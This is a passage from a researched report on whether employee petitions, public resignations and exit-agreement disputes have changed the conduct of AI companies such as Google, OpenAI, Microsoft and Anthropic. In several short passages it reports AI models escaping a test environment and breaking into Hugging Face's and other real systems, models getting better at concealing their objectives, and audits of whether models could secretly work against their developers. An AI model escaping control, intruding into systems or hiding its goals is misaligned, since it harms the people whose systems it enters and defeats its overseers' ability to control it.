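OpenAI said its agreement protected three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. Some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording. Staff protested, at least one senior employee left, and some users boycotted ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military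 contracts* (Nolan, 2026).

By May the contract appeared to contain a guarantee against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, according to Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI. He warned that OpenAI had published only part of the text and that other clauses might undo the guarantee. OpenAI said it kept full control of its "safety stack", the safeguards it runs around its models.

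If the guarantee is enforceable, it matters more than a line in a mission statement, because it limits what a powerful customer may do. It is still much less than the signatories asked for, since OpenAI kept the deal. Nobody outside the company can say how much the 100 signatures contributed, because staff, customers and journalists were all criticizing OpenAI at about the same time. Altman may have worried most about the customers.

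Google is a rough comparison. It faced the same Pentagon demands that spring and had about eight times as many signatories, but it attracted much less public attention. If signatures had been the main influence, one might expect Google to have ended up with the stricter contract.

### Google signs anyway

Turner had been trying since February to stop Google from making a deal like OpenAI's. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), he says he had little faith in ordinary petitions because Google had already ignored a large one about its contracts with immigration agencies, and he thought its executives had hardened the company against the usual tactics. He guessed that they would not care if 100 random research engineers quit, because AI teams depend on a few stars who are very hard to replace. He thought that losing ten of those stars, or even one, might be enough to change the decision.

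Turner wrote a petition addressed to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner collected about 250 signatures in a day or two. Dean later signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, a bold step for a Google executive. Turner wanted him to go further and threaten to resign if Google signed a deal without limits.

Turner believes Dean never made the threat, because Turner would have expected it to produce at least some binding terms. This is a guess about private conversations. Dean left Google in August to found a company, and no public evidence links his departure to the Pentagon.

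Turner also wrote a 25-page counteroffer with contract language and oversight mechanisms. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who never got back to him.

On Monday 27 April more than 600 Google employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to reject all classified military work. More than 20 were directors, senior directors or vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). The Pentagon keeps classified networks separate from the internet, so Google could not see what its models were doing there and would have to trust the Pentagon to honor any limits they negotiated. The employees therefore saw refusing all such work as "the only way to guarantee" that Google played no part in harmful uses.

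Google signed the same day. Under the contract, the Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". The two sides wrote that the system "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Bullock says such a phrase has no legal force. Google also accepted that it has no right to veto lawful government decisions and promised to adjust its safety filters at the government's request. A spokesperson called the deal an extension of an agreement from the previous November.

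Management later told staff in a memo that Google "proudly" works with the US military. By early May the letter had around 1,000 signatures, or 0.5% of Alphabet's workforce, and Google had not changed its position. Under the invented assumptions used for Maven, the original 600 signatories would have threatened the company with a $15 million loss instead of $100 million.

The count was low partly because organising had become difficult. A former engineer who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google responded to that protest by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the deal, because Google had never clearly told them. A third of the early signatories withheld their names for fear of retaliation.

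Google also had more to lose by refusing than in 2018. The American defence budget for 2026 included $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems, and Anthropic had just faced consequences for refusing. The industry would not have united behind a refusal either. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported that on 1 May the Pentagon named eight companies with agreements covering AI on classified networks.

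One part of the 2018 settlement may have survived. In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Google had set up several internal review programmes after Maven. If the drone review grew out of those programmes, Google was still using a procedure that staff helped bring about to turn down work a year after it dropped the pledge. But the company could have had other reasons to withdraw, and no review stopped the classified contract.

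### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Seven months before Google's deal, Microsoft cut off some services to a military customer after a long campaign by Microsoft employees. The campaign, No Azure for Apartheid, began in 2024 and was named after Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Its members wanted Microsoft to end its contracts with the Israeli military. They claimed well over a thousand signatures in a company of about 228,000 people, or roughly 1% of staff or less.

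Microsoft did not agree to the protesters' demands for more than a year. In May 2025 it said that internal and external reviews had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, though it acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. It also fired several protesters.

*'A million calls an hour'* (2025), by Harry Davies and Yuval Abraham, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of enormous numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The Guardian published it on 6 August as part of a joint investigation with two Israeli outlets. Nine days later Microsoft announced a second review, with help from an outside law firm. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli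 defence ministry. He said Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and credited the Guardian's reporting.

The timing suggests that press coverage was the immediate cause. Petitions and protests had failed for over a year, and Microsoft reopened the question within days of a detailed news story. Protesters occupied part of the headquarters campus and then Smith's office while the second review was already under way, so the occupations did not prompt it, but they probably made it harder for Microsoft to drop the matter.

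Still, some employees did contribute to the decision, by supplying the press with facts that executives could not easily deny. Davies and Abraham relied on leaked Microsoft documents and on sources who included people at the company. Smith learned little from the signatures because he already knew that some of his staff were angry. The article made it public that a customer appeared to be breaking Microsoft's own rules.

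Microsoft gave up revenue from one unit and risked offending a government, but it kept other work for Israel, including cybersecurity. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had already moved its data elsewhere soon after the article appeared.

### A petition that the bosses signed

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" that work. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, and the total soon reached 1,224.

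One count, reproduced by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, found that the signatories included 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These shares are approximate because they are based on LinkedIn headcounts. Anthropic's share is about twice the share of Alphabet's staff who signed the Maven petition.

Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the text, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The petition is odd because some of the people with the power to slow the companies down were asking somebody else for the means to do it.

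The signatories had a decent argument for addressing the government. They said competition makes it very hard for any company to slow down alone, and if that is right, a demand aimed at one employer might achieve little. Mowshowitz calls the wording masterful because people with quite different views of the danger could sign it. He is probably right that a stronger text would have drawn fewer signatures.

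The mild wording also meant that no employer had to do anything. Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told her that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects superintelligent AI to be lethal, complained that the signatories had played down the danger, and wrote that a bridge would be closed at once if experts disagreed this badly about whether it would collapse.

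Staff could have written a more demanding letter that week. On 21 July OpenAI had disclosed that its models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Several outside experts thought the break-in might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company had promised to pause development. OpenAI did not confirm whether it had. The 350 signatories at OpenAI could have tested that promise by asking their managers to say publicly whether the threshold had been crossed. Altman did say that the break-in forced OpenAI to pause its model training, so it affected the company more directly than the letter did.

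Signing may also have felt less safe than the list of executives suggests. Almost a quarter of the first signatories (267 of 1,134) stayed anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, even though their own leaders welcomed the statement.

The letter could still constrain a company later. An Anthropic employee who wants a slower release can now point to her chief executive's signature on it. Amodei also announced the November release pause in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which echoes the letter's title. But he had signed the letter himself, so we can't tell from the similar titles whether his staff persuaded him or he already agreed with them.

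### The cases side by side

The table sorts the outcomes by whether the employer changed its wording, its procedures or an actual decision.

| Case | What staff asked for | Signatures and share of staff | What the employer changed | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | Cancel the contract and refuse future military work | About 4,000 of 85,000 (5%) | Decision: did not renew. Wording: weapons pledge. Procedure: internal reviews | After a year, no AI work on Maven but some cloud hosting; pledge removed in 2025 |
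| Microsoft, 2024–25 | End contracts with the Israeli military | Over 1,000 of 228,000 (about 1% or less) | Decision: disabled some services for one unit, after press reports | Other Israeli work continued |
| Google, "We Will Not Be Divided", 2026 | Refuse the Pentagon's terms | About 800 of 200,000 (0.4%) | Nothing visible | Google signed two months later |
| OpenAI, same letter | Refuse the Pentagon's terms | About 100 of under 10,000 (just over 1%) | Wording: promised to renegotiate parts of the contract, after a wider backlash | The deal stood |
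| Google, classified work, 2026 | Refuse all classified work | 600, later 1,000, of 200,000 (0.3–0.5%) | Nothing visible | The contract stood |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Government help to build tools for slowing AI | 1,224 (about 4% at the three main companies) | Wording: two companies endorsed it | Too early to judge |

Among the petitions that asked an employer to give something up, the one against Maven was signed by the largest share of staff and won the most. With so few cases, that could easily be chance. The Maven contract was also the smallest at stake, and Google's managers had not yet learned how to resist petitions.

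### What researchers have found, and what they miss

Haydn Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) surveyed six years of campaigns by AI researchers and engineers, including Maven. He attributed their successes to a coherent shared culture and to strong bargaining power, since companies were competing for scarce talent. He thought both might weaken. At Google, bargaining power seems to have weakened for most staff, although Turner's account suggests that a handful of people still had as much as ever.

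*The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan, 2021) examines why workers think they should have a say at all. It covers about a decade of protests and identifies three kinds of claim. Some workers say that the technology will be used on them, some that they should control what their labour produces, and some that they know the system better than the people deciding how to use it. Before a harm can be stopped, somebody has to decide whether it counts as a harm, and management usually reserves that decision for itself.

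Classified contracts seriously weaken the third claim. An engineer who worked on Maven could describe what the software did with drone footage. The 2026 signatories' main complaint was that nobody at Google would know what Gemini was doing on a classified network, so they could never come back with evidence of misuse the way Microsoft's employees could.

Studies like these depend mostly on protests that became public, which makes petitions look more successful than they are. If staff started 100 petitions and ten succeeded, the true success rate would be 10%. But if journalists reported eight of the successes and only 18 of the 90 failures, a researcher relying on news reports would find 26 petitions and a success rate of 31%. Some successes are also overlooked. Gizmodo mentions that in 2015 employees and users defeated a Google ban on sexually explicit blogs, a case that campaigners rarely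 cite. Studies of petitions also miss cases where managers give way after a private conversation, because staff then have no need to petition.

For *It's about power* (2023), David Widder, Laura Dabbish and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 people about ethical concerns at work. Participants worried about military uses, surveillance and much else, but often lacked the power to resolve their concerns because of insecure jobs or their employers' incentives. Most of these disputes would never appear in an archive of protests.

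A study's findings also depend on when it was written. Belfield wrote less than two years after Google gave in to the petition, when the Maven contract had lapsed and the weapons pledge was in force, so he could fairly count both as achievements. Anyone repeating his survey after April 2026 would have to record that Google had dropped the pledge and sold the Pentagon a far more capable system on looser terms.

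## Do public resignations change what companies do?

Executives can discount a petition because signing it requires little sacrifice from most employees. Publicly resigning over safety or ethics is a much greater sacrifice. Since 2024, five such resignations have attracted wide attention. After four of them, the company made few visible changes. Within a week of Jacob Coxon leaving Anthropic in September 2026, chief executives made large promises, but they were also under several other pressures to do so.

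### Five resignations

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives view counts for Jan Leike's and Mrinank Sharma's posts on X, and Axios' *Scoop* gives one for Coxon's. Zoë Hitzig and David Robinson published essays instead, so they have no comparable figures.

| Who | Role | Complaint | What they gave up | Reach | Visible change soon afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
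| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Led research on controlling superintelligent AI | Safety came second to "shiny products" | A senior job; effect on shares unclear | 6.1 million views | New safety committee of the board, but his team broken up |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Senior safety researcher | Pressure to "set aside what matters most" | His job; effect on shares unclear | About 1 million views in 48 hours | None |
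| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, February 2026 | Research scientist | Advertising in ChatGPT | Her job; effect on shares unclear | Essay in The New York Times | None |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Pretraining researcher | A reckless race to superintelligence | His job and all his Anthropic shares | Over 115 million views | Promises to slow down and admit outside evaluators |
| David Robinson, OpenAI, October 2026 | Led the writing of safety reports | A culture of trial and error | His job; effect on shares unclear | Essay in The Atlantic | None |

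Leike was probably the most influential inside his company. OpenAI broke up his team as he left, and eleven days after his posts it announced a board safety committee that included its chief executive, Sam Altman. The committee was a change of procedure, but a weak check on Altman because he sat on it. Leike joined Anthropic the same month, so OpenAI lost him to a competitor.

Sharma's case shows that a very general complaint gives even a willing company little to act on. According to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, he posted a two-page letter with footnotes about "interconnected crises" that went well beyond AI, and planned to become "invisible" and study poetry. His resignation evidently did not stop Anthropic from loosening its Responsible Scaling Policy later that month.

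Hitzig's objection was much narrower. She thought ChatGPT's users had trusted it with an "archive of human candor" that advertising would tempt OpenAI to exploit. The company had promised to label the ads and keep them from influencing answers, but she predicted that it would eventually override its own rules. She could not stop the rollout, which had already begun, but she pointed outsiders to a specific company promise they could monitor.

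Tech Brew counted at least four "loud" departures that week. Two were co-founders of Elon Musk's xAI who left with friendly farewells and no complaint about safety, so anyone counting safety resignations should check what each person wrote.

Robinson had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and, by his own account, led the writing of the safety reports that accompany its major products. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's name for releasing systems and fixing the problems that appear. He argued that it "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

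OpenAI became more cautious at about the time the head of its safety systems team left, but before his essay drew attention. Yicai's *OpenAI安全系统团队负责人辞职* (2026) puts his departure in the week before 3 October. Headlines on the same site from 27 and 29 September report that OpenAI had again paused training of its most advanced model and delayed a release. News of his essay came on 3 October, so the essay cannot explain those decisions, though anything he said to colleagues beforehand might have contributed.

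### Why one post reached so many people

Coxon's post had about 19 times as many views as Leike's and over 100 times as many as Sharma's. These figures slightly exaggerate the difference. Sharma's count covers only two days, and X counts repeat views, so fewer than 115 million people account for Coxon's 115 million views. The gap is still enormous, and seniority cannot explain it, because Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months.

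Lichtenberg points to the public mood. When Leike resigned, data centres were barely a political issue. Polls first found majority opposition to them in February and March 2026, around the time of Sharma's letter. By September, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey disagreed that building data centres rapidly was a good thing, and 77% were worried about electricity prices. People who already resented the AI industry over their bills may have been more receptive to warnings that it could kill them.

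He also suggests a less flattering explanation, an "availability cascade". This is Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which people find a belief more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it themselves. The belief can be true or false, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't make his warning more likely to be right than Sharma's. A cascade can also start by chance, for example when a popular account shares a post early on.

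An employee who is deciding whether to resign can control what she writes and when she leaves, but not whether the country is angry about data centres. Five cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but if only one public resignation in five gets an audience like Coxon's, most people who resign publicly will give up their influence inside the company for a few days of news coverage.

### What giving up shares shows

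Coxon responded to the suspicion that his warning was marketing by telling Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." Anthropic's employees must stay for six months before any of their shares vest, and he left after four.

Economists call this kind of sacrifice a costly signal. A statement is better evidence of sincerity when it requires a sacrifice that only a sincere person would be willing to make, because otherwise an insincere person could make it just as easily.

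Suppose 100 researchers are considering resigning publicly. Fifty are frightened of AI and 50 mainly want attention. If resigning costs them nothing, all 100 do it, and there is a 50% chance that any one of them is sincere. If each would forfeit $1 million in shares, perhaps 30 of the frightened researchers still resign, but only three of the attention-seekers do. The public can then be about 91% confident that any one of these 33 is sincere.

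The forfeiture has also kept 20 frightened people quiet. Unvested shares therefore make public warnings more believable but rarer, and a company that wanted fewer warnings could happily accept that trade-off.

Coxon attacked both Anthropic and its main competitor, OpenAI, where he had worked before and still owned shares. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes him saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". His shares make him a less neutral judge of which company is worse. But they would probably lose value if governments banned the race to superintelligence, so he has a financial reason to hope that nobody acts on his main warning.

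An employee can also resign sincerely without knowing of any wrongdoing. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". His post was mostly a forecast, and he had not accused Anthropic of breaking a specific promise.

Listeners may have to choose between a witness who gave up more by resigning and one who saw more of the company. People who leave before their shares vest have usually had little time to see anything go wrong. Robinson could describe three and a half years at OpenAI, but someone who stayed that long has presumably kept a good deal of stock. Axios makes the same assumption about researchers who left Google over safety after years of work.

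That is one reason the reaction of Coxon's former colleagues was so useful. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team on overseeing AI systems, knew much more about the company's safety work than Coxon did, and they still worked there. By confirming parts of his account, they risked annoying their employer shortly before it sold shares to the public. The risk may have been smaller than it looked, since employees are fairly safe repeating their boss's opinion, even in stronger words, and Amodei himself had put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

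### September 2026, day by day

*Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that on 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke publicly about the rapid advance of AI. He was one of a growing number of researchers who expressed concern before Coxon did.

Coxon posted on Tuesday 8 September. (The Associated Press report by Huamani (2026), *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, gives this date; Fortune's first story said Monday.) The same day, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion, and told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model much more powerful than any it had released.

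By Wednesday morning Hubinger and Marks had replied. Marks, who said he was speaking only for himself, wrote that Anthropic's senior employees were more worried than its junior ones. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Hubinger qualified his support, as he thought the risk from current models was low and the danger would come from AI systems that help build ever more capable successors.

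Politicians responded almost as quickly. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce legislation to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. Representative Lori Trahan, who had already introduced a bill on advanced AI, said it was "past time for Congress to get off the sidelines". Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister asked for an international treaty on superintelligence.

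On 11 September, Bloomberg reported that Altman had told OpenAI's staff the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading companies. The story, summarised in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026), gave recent cases of models escaping human control as one of the reasons.

The most specific promise came on Saturday 12 September, when Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. On Sunday Altman backed "pacing" AI development, a term Amodei had been using. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he conceded this would have a downside but thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence in American AI companies.

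Two days later, Altman wrote that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, but that slowing down did not mean stopping (Constantin 2026, *Sam Altman*). On 23 September, he told the United Nations Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable and asked for global standards (Stanciuc 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*).

### What was already under way

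Some of the most expensive steps Anthropic and OpenAI took came before Coxon's post and can't be credited to him. After their models broke into real computer systems in the summer, both companies said they were pausing some evaluations while they added safeguards. According to Nolan, both also took steps to pause training while they investigated, partly in response to the July staff letter. Anthropic had said it would "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

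The effect of Coxon's resignation is hard to separate from that of the break-ins, because the break-ins also influenced him. He told Axios that the danger was evident in the recent incidents. If the same events frightened Coxon into resigning and Altman into considering a slowdown, Altman would have considered one after the resignation even if he had never read Coxon's post.

OpenAI also had practical reasons to slow down. Its new Astra model was so popular that the company was short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan (Siddiqui, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026). A company that cannot serve all its customers gives up less by training fewer models. A summit between the American and Chinese presidents was also weeks away (The News International, *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?*,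 2026), so a chief executive who wanted governments to coordinate had good reason to speak then.

The effect of the planned share offerings is harder to assess. Anthropic had submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June, as Anthropic (2026) announced at the time, and OpenAI was preparing an offering too. A company about to sell shares has a reason to make promises about safety, because it wants to reassure nervous customers and regulators. But it also wants investors to expect rapid growth, and a real slowdown would disappoint them, so the offerings explain promises better than they explain costly action.

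Altman's evaluator pledge is the post's most plausible effect, because it was specific and came four days later. If, after the summer's break-ins, there was already a 15% chance in any week that he would make such a pledge, and the post raised this to 20%, then there would be a 25% chance that the post caused a pledge made that week. If the post had instead raised the chance from 2% to 20%, there would be a 90% chance that it caused the pledge.

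Altman made no such promise in the seven weeks between OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's post. That only slightly favours the lower starting figure, because even with a 15% chance each week, seven weeks would pass without a promise about a third of the time. Mowshowitz also describes Altman's promise as a response to Anthropic's. If so, Altman's immediate reason was that a competitor had made OpenAI look less careful. Coxon may have helped push Anthropic into making its promise, but giving outsiders that much access raises difficult security and legal questions, and Anthropic had probably been working on them for longer than a few days.

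The case that Coxon influenced politicians is stronger. Sanders, Trahan and Cruz had all heard about dangerous AI before, and they spoke that week in response to the resignation, though Trahan's bill came before it. Coxon probably had more effect on when people spoke, and how many did, than on what the companies had decided to do.

### What had happened by December

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the outside organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz thinks all four were good choices and is glad OpenAI gave them access voluntarily. But he says the arrangement falls short of the access Altman promised, and notes that OpenAI's announcement did not mention that promise. The company instead presented the agreements as fulfilling commitments under the White House Accord.

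The assessors see some of what OpenAI's own researchers see, such as source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to find out whether the models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR can choose what to investigate within OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries things and is rewarded for success. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own staff.

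The publication rules limit what outsiders will learn. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may tell readers about the refusal. A worried employee could therefore point an assessor towards a problem, which is a new channel for voice, but Apollo could not publish it on her word alone.

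This is a real change of procedure, made within ten weeks. Altman's promise to slow down is much harder to check. Since he said that pacing is not stopping, OpenAI could keep training and releasing models without plainly breaking his promise. An employee would need to know how fast the company had planned to go to tell whether it had slowed down.

Anthropic was more guarded when it wrote for investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz concludes from the October prospectus that the company would admit embedded evaluators but would pace its development only if the whole industry did. Anthropic nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November. This was the costliest step any of the companies took that autumn, but it came twelve weeks after Coxon's post, when Amodei was already campaigning for legislation.

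As of 4 December, Congress had not enacted the main proposals on frontier AI, including a revised version of Trahan's bill, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

Coxon evidently did not think the companies had done enough. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he spoke outside its San Francisco headquarters to more than 100 protesters who wanted a ban on using AI to autonomously build more powerful AI. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, was in New York that day telling an audience at the stock exchange about the company's "safety-first" culture.

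### What Anthropic told investors

After Coxon's post, the investor Azeem Azhar wrote that if Anthropic was intellectually honest, the risk of catastrophe should appear in its prospectus, the document in which a company describes itself to potential shareholders. A prospectus is a better place to look than a blog post. The State of AI argues that talking about extinction had been easy for Anthropic because it set the company apart from its competitors, whereas the company can be held legally liable for what it says about risks in a prospectus.

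Anthropic passed the test in its IPO filing of 26 October, where it told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people "within our organization" shared this concern. It also warned that its models were getting better at concealing their objectives. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that risks take up nearly a third of the 335 pages.

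But passing the test is weak evidence of Coxon's influence. Amodei had discussed such risks for years, and before the resignation Gizmodo had relayed a CNBC report that the prospectus would name public hostility to AI as a key risk. Comparing the October text with the June draft would show whether Anthropic added the sentence about its own staff after Coxon, Hubinger and Marks spoke.

A prospectus can also show whether managers expect to lose money by disappointing people who believed their promises. Relevant warnings would be that researchers might resign over safety, or that customers might leave if Anthropic lost its reputation for caution. The filing provides only partial evidence of such an expectation. Anthropic warned that its dispute with the Pentagon could do "significant reputational harm", and Nolan counts Amodei's own reputation among the notable risks. Mowshowitz titles the section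 of his commentary on staff "Anthropic Is Nothing Without Its People", adapting a slogan that OpenAI's employees posted during the 2023 crisis.

Almost every technology company, though, warns investors that it may struggle to keep key employees, who might leave for more money, a competitor or a less demanding job. None of the warnings that attracted most attention was about researchers resigning on principle, and neither was any of Mowshowitz's ten main conclusions from the filing.

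Companies also have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of, since investors may sue over one they left out. A warning about principled resignations would therefore have been only modest evidence that Anthropic took the threat seriously.

Anthropic warned investors that its views on AI safety could also bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). The dispute with the Pentagon had already shown that a company can lose customers by keeping a promise. For staff to discipline Anthropic by threatening its reputation, the threat has to outweigh the loss of customers as well as the profits from moving faster.

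The resignation did not seem to deter investors much. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, ten weeks after Coxon's post. It had more than 5,000 employees, so losing one pretraining researcher could hardly have affected its value directly. The share price fell considerably over the following week, but the resignation probably did not cause the fall, because buyers had known about it since September.

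Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) did give staff one new power. Employees other than the co-founders receive a special class of shares that carries no financial rights and can vote only on certain matters. Mowshowitz reads the rules as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside body that chooses most of the board. Staff who disagree with the founders gain very little from this. But if the trustees tried to restrain the founders, the founders could ask employees to side with them, much as OpenAI's staff sided with Altman in 2023.

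## Can companies make objecting too costly?

When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he gave up unvested shares. Until May 2024, a researcher who left OpenAI could also lose vested shares unless she promised never to criticise the company.

A company can deter employees from objecting through its control over their equity. It can also dismiss an employee who objects, or write confidentiality rules so broad that she can hardly describe a danger without breaking them. A non-disparagement agreement restricts her further by forbidding her to criticise the company, even if she uses only public information.

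Most of these powers have legitimate uses. A company cannot protect a powerful model from theft if it cannot stop its staff from sharing the model's details. But it can use the same powers just as effectively against someone who has found a real danger, and outsiders often cannot tell the two uses apart.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper published in Vox the terms of the separation agreement that OpenAI gave departing employees. The agreement banned them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from revealing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

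That equity consisted of units that entitled holders to a share of profits, and holders could sell them only in sales that OpenAI organised. The company's documents allowed it to exclude former employees from those sales, so someone who kept her units might never be able to sell them. Departing employees had 60 days to sign a release or lose their units. In two cases that Vox examined, the company's offer expired after seven days, which left little time to get legal advice.

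Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign. He stood to lose nearly $2 million, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. He said this was about 85% of his family's wealth.

OpenAI replied that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. But the threat of losing equity can silence people without being carried out. If a former employee holds $2 million in units and believes that criticising the company carries a 10% chance of losing them, speaking out costs her $200,000 on average, which would be enough to keep most people quiet.

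The secrecy clause also misled everyone else. Suppose ten people resign and four of them think the company is reckless. If all ten sign the agreement, the public hears no criticism and cannot know that the agreement is the reason, so the company looks the same as one whose former staff have no complaints.

OpenAI abandoned the arrangement within a week of its becoming public. Kokotajlo had written online about giving up his equity, and Piper obtained the agreement itself. Her article appeared the day Jan Leike posted his complaint about "shiny products", so people were already asking why other former employees had said so little. Sam Altman wrote the next day that he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. On 22 May Vox published company documents from April 2023 that he had signed and that gave OpenAI such powers. A day later OpenAI told former employees that it would not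 cancel their vested units, and released them from the non-disparagement terms unless the promise had been mutual. In June it agreed to let former staff join share sales on the same terms as current staff.

This is one of the clearer cases of people making an AI company change its behaviour. The old policy was in writing, OpenAI reversed it days after it was exposed, and the company had no other obvious reason to do so. The reversal cost little money, but OpenAI gave up power over people who knew a great deal about it. The change depended on a departing employee who was willing to risk a fortune and on reporters who could prove his account.

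### What the "Right to Warn" letter asked for

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them, all from OpenAI, withheld their names. The letter made four requests of AI companies.

"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" called on companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks and to stop punishing such criticism by interfering with vested equity. OpenAI had just conceded most of this. In July 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its own severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses and said it would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns. It later added a commitment on the subject to its Responsible Scaling Policy. But Sofia Liguori's complaint about Google DeepMind shows that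 the practice has not disappeared from the industry.

The signatories also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. In October 2024, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns, and Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of its safety policy anonymously. California has since required the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, but the reports go to the company's own officers and directors rather than to an independent organisation.

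Another request was for a culture of open criticism, in which staff could raise concerns with the public as well as the board, as long as they protected trade secrets. Outsiders would struggle to verify such a culture, because a company can endorse open criticism in a policy and still leave staff afraid to speak up.

The signatories' boldest request was that companies promise not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. This would let employees decide for themselves that the company's procedures had failed, and few executives would want that. European law now gives some protection of this kind, but only for reports of lawbreaking.

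### Google's protesters and Ryan Beiermeister

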